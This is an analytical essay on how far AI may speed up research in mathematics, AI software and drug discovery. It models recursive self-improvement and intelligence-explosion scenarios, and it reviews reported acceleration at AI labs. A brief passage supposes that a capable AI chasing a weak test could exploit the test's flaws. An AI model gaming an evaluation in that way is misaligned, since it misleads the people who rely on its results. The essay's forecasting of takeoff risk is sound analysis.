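Weitzman's model fits drug screening only in part. He expected good ideas to accumulate faster than anyone could develop them, but GSK's seventy antibiotic screens gave only five leads, and the company could have paid to develop more. Its searches covered an enormous number of combinations in a region with few good ones, so the prioritised-search model describes the problem better. In diseases where screens do give leads, the cost of trials becomes the limit, as the speed-up formula predicts.

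Genomics is closer to what Weitzman described. Companies have tested only about 1% of the genetically supported gene-disease pairs in people. Many of the rest would make poor targets, and finding out which ones is slow. Casgevy took 16 years from genome scan to approval, so a faster scan would have made little difference.

Computer algebra helped most where calculation took nearly all the effort and physicists had already chosen the problem. Jones (2026) makes the general point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer may do a calculation in almost no time, but a person still has to choose which calculation is worth doing. For the electron's magnetism, the limit was eventually experimental rather than theoretical, because two measurements of the fine-structure constant, α, disagreed.

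Theorem provers had the opposite problem to drug companies. They could confirm a result with very little computation but could not judge well what to try first, so faster computers barely helped. Language models provided that ranking, and understanding the answers has since become the slow step.

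## What do these cases imply for forecasts of AI-driven research?

Forecasters disagree about what will happen once AI has taken over the parts of research it does well. Some expect the remaining parts to limit the pace of research, as clinical trials did in drug discovery. Others expect AI to take over those parts too, including building better AI. The older technologies offer no precedent for that, since a screening robot, for example, could not design a better screening robot.

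### If AI improves AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems. Naam's sceptical essay *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) describes a widespread belief among AI researchers and entrepreneurs that this will lead to a "fast takeoff", a sudden jump in what AI can do. The pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, notes that in some economic models automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

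The best-known argument for a takeoff comes from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, meaning the algorithms and training methods, not the chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software again, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

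If r is 2, total research has to grow 1.41-fold for efficiency to double again. The AI workforce has already doubled, so the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, total research has to grow fourfold while the workforce only doubles, so the next doubling takes twice as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
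|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | About 500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | About 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | About 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | About 20 months |

Small changes in r around 1 therefore make a very large difference, and nobody knows r precisely. In a follow-up, Davidson and Houlden used values from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that fully automating AI research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

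Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* relies more on growth in computing. According to i-SCOOP, it multiplies yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times or more from better algorithms, which gives roughly tenfold growth a year. At that rate, if the world could run 1,000 human-level AIs at first, it could run 100 million after five years. Without growth in investment, the same figures give about 1.8 million.

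### If chips or experiments run short

The simplest version of Forethought's argument treats research effort as the only input. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so the elasticity of substitution matters here as it did for laboratories. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it for researchers and computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One version gave 2.58, which would let extra AI researchers make up for scarce chips without limit. When they took into account that useful experiments require increasingly large models, the estimate fell to about zero. In that case, a hundred times as many AI researchers would add nothing without more chips. The data came from four AI companies, which is too few to decide between the two versions.

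An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the computing allotted to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59% in the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. AI could still help by choosing better experiments, just as a good predictor let the hypothetical drug company find a success with half the tests.

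Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes one of the earliest forecasts, by Benjamin Todd. Extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, Todd forecasts that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records).

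Some of the 20-year gap comes from definitions, because AI research is one occupation with easily measured results. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical breakthroughs. A few days before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Metaculus forecasters still expected one in about 2035. One miss that large is a reason to distrust distant dates for work that a computer can check, but it is weak evidence about other work.

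### Longer tasks, but weaker judgement

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026. At that rate, it would grow tenfold a year and reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in late 2028.

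The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

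A program can check the answers to these tasks, and AI companies also find it easiest to train models on tasks of this kind. METR's researchers therefore added work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

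Performance on real work is much weaker than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's own records, using a stricter standard of 80% success. A projection for September gives 26.7 hours, but from the records he derives horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. Naam acknowledges objections, including that people sometimes give agents impossible tasks.

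The gap is much smaller at 50% success, METR's usual standard. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is perhaps a tenth of the 27 hours. If they also fail one in five 12-minute tasks, length is probably not their main difficulty. Unclear instructions and missing background would cause failures on tasks of any length, and benchmark designers try hard to remove both.

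### Is AI research already faster?

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On METR's main measure, an index of many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

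METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would account for a speed-up by a factor of about 1.8. If the pace has increased by a factor of only 1.4, AI would account for about 1.3. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

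Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had said in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 using figures from a private version of the same document.

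As with cheap tests in drug research, nobody knows how closely a benchmark index tracks the quality that matters. A company can raise its models' scores by training them on similar tasks. METR's staff considered whether Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would help explain why the two comparisons had different results.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. It adds that AI wrote most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

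Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He also said that people would continue to oversee the process. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

Both statements can be true. If progress would otherwise have slowed because the easy improvements were gone, AI could contribute a lot while the index rose at its old rate. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after three further releases. But his remark is the only evidence that AI has already sped up research at Google, and the measured trend does not support it. He also has a commercial interest in presenting Google as a leader.

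### What 46% can tell a forecaster

OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

If all the work consisted of such tasks, and the agents' successes took people no time while the failures took as long as before, people would spend 54% of the time they used to. That is a speed-up of 1/0.54, or about 1.85. With the March figure, it would have been 1.30. These are upper limits only if nothing else changes, and the real speed-up could be higher or lower.

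| Assumption about the two-to-four-hour tasks | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| They are all the work, and successes cost no human time | 1.85 |
| As above, but checking each result takes a tenth of the original time | 1.56 |
| They are half the work, and nothing else gets faster | 1.30 |
| They are half the work, and checking takes a tenth of the original time | 1.22 |
| They are all the work, and a failed attempt still saves half the time | 3.70 |

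Checking matters because nobody knows in advance which 46% are right. Researchers also presumably hold back tasks that they expect agents to fail. Success rates vary widely by task too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 21% failure rate on those checks and a 75% failure rate on code for running finished models. If a project needs equal amounts of both kinds of work, the speedup is limited to 1/(0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.75), or about 2.1, because most of the remaining work is the kind that agents do badly.

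On the other hand, an agent can work while its user does something else, and can run experiments that nobody would have had time for. By August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the number of experiments per active experimenter was at a record high. OpenAI warns that it also had far more computing power than before, which may explain some of the extra experiments.

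People still directed much of the work. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal share of researchers' use of agents.

### How far the analogy goes

A screening robot that tested compounds in 1995 still did only that ten years later, so scientists had to find and deal with the next bottleneck themselves. Current AI can move on to the next bottleneck because it proposes ideas, writes the code to test them, interprets the results and drafts the paper. In a small example of this at OpenAI, several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments had fewer visitors in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

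By the measure in Clancy's model of automated invention, AI is also taking over tasks far faster than any earlier tool in the four histories. In that model, the pace of progress depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks, and they take over 2.3% of the remaining ones each year. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents failed to complete unaided fell from 77% to 54%, a 30% drop in seven months. The OpenAI figures cover only one company and one kind of task, and the hardest tasks may take much longer to automate.

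Limited judgement also held theorem provers back, and AI's judgement has since improved. But METR's results suggest that it is much weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly, and choosing a research direction is one of those tasks.

The physical limits on research in these cases apply almost unchanged to AI-driven research. AI does not make cells divide faster or patients fall ill sooner, and someone still has to recruit the patients. Careful experimental design can sometimes reduce the number of experiments needed, but a researcher cannot deduce a new drug's side effects from what is already known.

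Weak proxies are also a problem for AI-driven research, and perhaps a worse one. If AI proposes a hundred times as many candidates but researchers select among them with a test of low validity, the chosen candidate will be barely better than before. A capable AI that tries hard to score well on such a test may also find candidates that exploit the test's flaws, much as the top hits in a drug screen are often artefacts. Unlike a screening robot, an AI could also help build a better test.

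Early theorem provers barely affected mathematics partly because few mathematicians used them. Low adoption is much less of an obstacle now. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at list prices.

### Could AI raise output and slow science?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who compared faster paper production to adding lanes before a toll booth, think AI could even slow science. One reason is that AI can multiply errors in the software that scientists write. Another is that people could lose understanding if researchers accept predictions they cannot explain. AI could also lead scientists to keep a wrong theory for longer. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' movements by adding ever more circles to a model with the Earth at its centre. With AI to fit the circles, they could have made excellent predictions and had less reason to look for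 a better theory.

An invented example shows how more output could mean less progress. A field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 50 matter, and its members have time to read 200. If they choose at random, they read ten that matter. If AI then triples the number of papers but only doubles the number that matter, the 200 they read will include only about seven that matter.

One reply is that AI can also help people choose what to read. If it made readers three times as likely as chance to pick a paper that matters, they would read 20 papers in the same example. Whether AI can do this depends on its judgement, which METR found weak. It is better at checking code, calculations and formal proofs for definite errors, which would address some of Narayanan and Kapoor's worries about software.

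Like any simple chart of discoveries over time, their historical evidence is also open to the objection that progress might have slowed more without the extra papers.

Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since both output and major results rose. It helped that proofs could be checked easily and reliably, so the good ones were not lost among many wrong ones. The complaint about understanding still applies, as nobody has a satisfying explanation of the Riemann proof. The prediction is much more plausible in fields where checking is slow, such as nutrition or much of psychology, and the studies of AI's effect on papers so far do not rule it out.

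### Four questions for a forecaster

These histories suggest four questions to ask about any field. How much does the final check on a result cost, and how valid is it? What share of the steps can machines do? Does the tool extend the search to areas researchers had neglected? How long does it take before anyone can use a result? The table answers these questions for three fields. Its ranges are rough judgements of the rate of major results relative to what people would achieve without modern AI.

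| | Mathematics | AI software research | Drug discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final check | Cheap and almost perfectly valid | Benchmarks are cheap but only partly valid; large training runs are expensive | Valid, but takes years and hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Steps that machines can do | Most, except choosing problems and understanding the answers | Perhaps half of medium-length tasks, and little of the planning | Most of the early design and analysis, little of the trials |
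| Wider search | Yes, by combining distant theories | More experiments; little evidence about new directions | Possibly, if models cover neglected targets |
| Lag to use | Days to check, years to understand | Weeks to months | About eight years from first human trial |
| Speed-up | 5 to 50 times for famous posed problems; 1 to 3 times for new theory | 1.3 to 4 times until 2028, with a small chance of far more | 1.1 to 2 times by the late 2030s |

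**Mathematics.** A list of problems made in advance gives a fair baseline for the rate of discovery. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in the next 25 years. AI then helped to solve at least two more, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, within three months. Two a year would be 50 times the old rate, and one every five years would be five times. The lower figure is the safer guess for a longer period, because problems this famous are few and the easiest for AI may have been solved first.

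The gain is much less certain for new theory. Mathematicians value definitions and explanations that change how they think, and no program can confirm that a definition is good. AI may free their time for such work, or they may need that time to understand machine proofs.

**AI software research.** The lower end of the range comes from METR's comparison with all developers, after removing the part that AI did not cause. The upper end is what the simple limit would be if agents completed three quarters of the tasks unaided instead of 46%. It is also somewhat above the threefold pace that METR considered already possible at Anthropic. Google's steady trend is a reason to take seriously figures near the lower end, or even below it.

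A takeoff would exceed the range. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, combining that with Davidson and Houlden's guesses gives about a 24% chance that AI then fits more than three years of progress into one, and about an 8% chance of more than ten years. Someone who puts automation at 10% would get 6% and 2%. Evidence that would change these estimates includes agents doing a rising share of planning, and signs that companies with more AI researchers but no more chips are pulling ahead.

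**Drug discovery.** Free laboratory and animal work would bring roughly the lower end of the range. Larger gains have to come from choosing better candidates. In the invented case described earlier, 1% of candidates are good and a company takes forward the top one in 10,000. Under Scannell and Bosley's model, raising the correlation between test and outcome from 0.3 to 0.4 then increases the share of good choices from about 12% to 21%, which nearly doubles the number of drugs per trial. That is the top of the range, and it would be hard to reach because decades of better tools did not clearly improve the correlation.

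Amodei's prediction of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years implies at least a fivefold speed-up. About one drug in ten now succeeds in trials, so getting five times as many drugs per trial would require half the drugs tested to succeed. In the same invented case, that means a correlation of about 0.6. Even choosing candidates perfectly would give at most a tenfold gain unless trials became quicker or cheaper.

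Because of the wait, any gain would also take years to show. If AI cut the average time between a genetic discovery and the first human trial from 13 years to three, a project based on a 2026 discovery would reach patients in about 2037 instead of 2047. Approvals before the early 2030s will mostly come from drugs that companies had already chosen, so a flat number of new drugs in 2030 would be weak evidence that AI had not sped up drug research.
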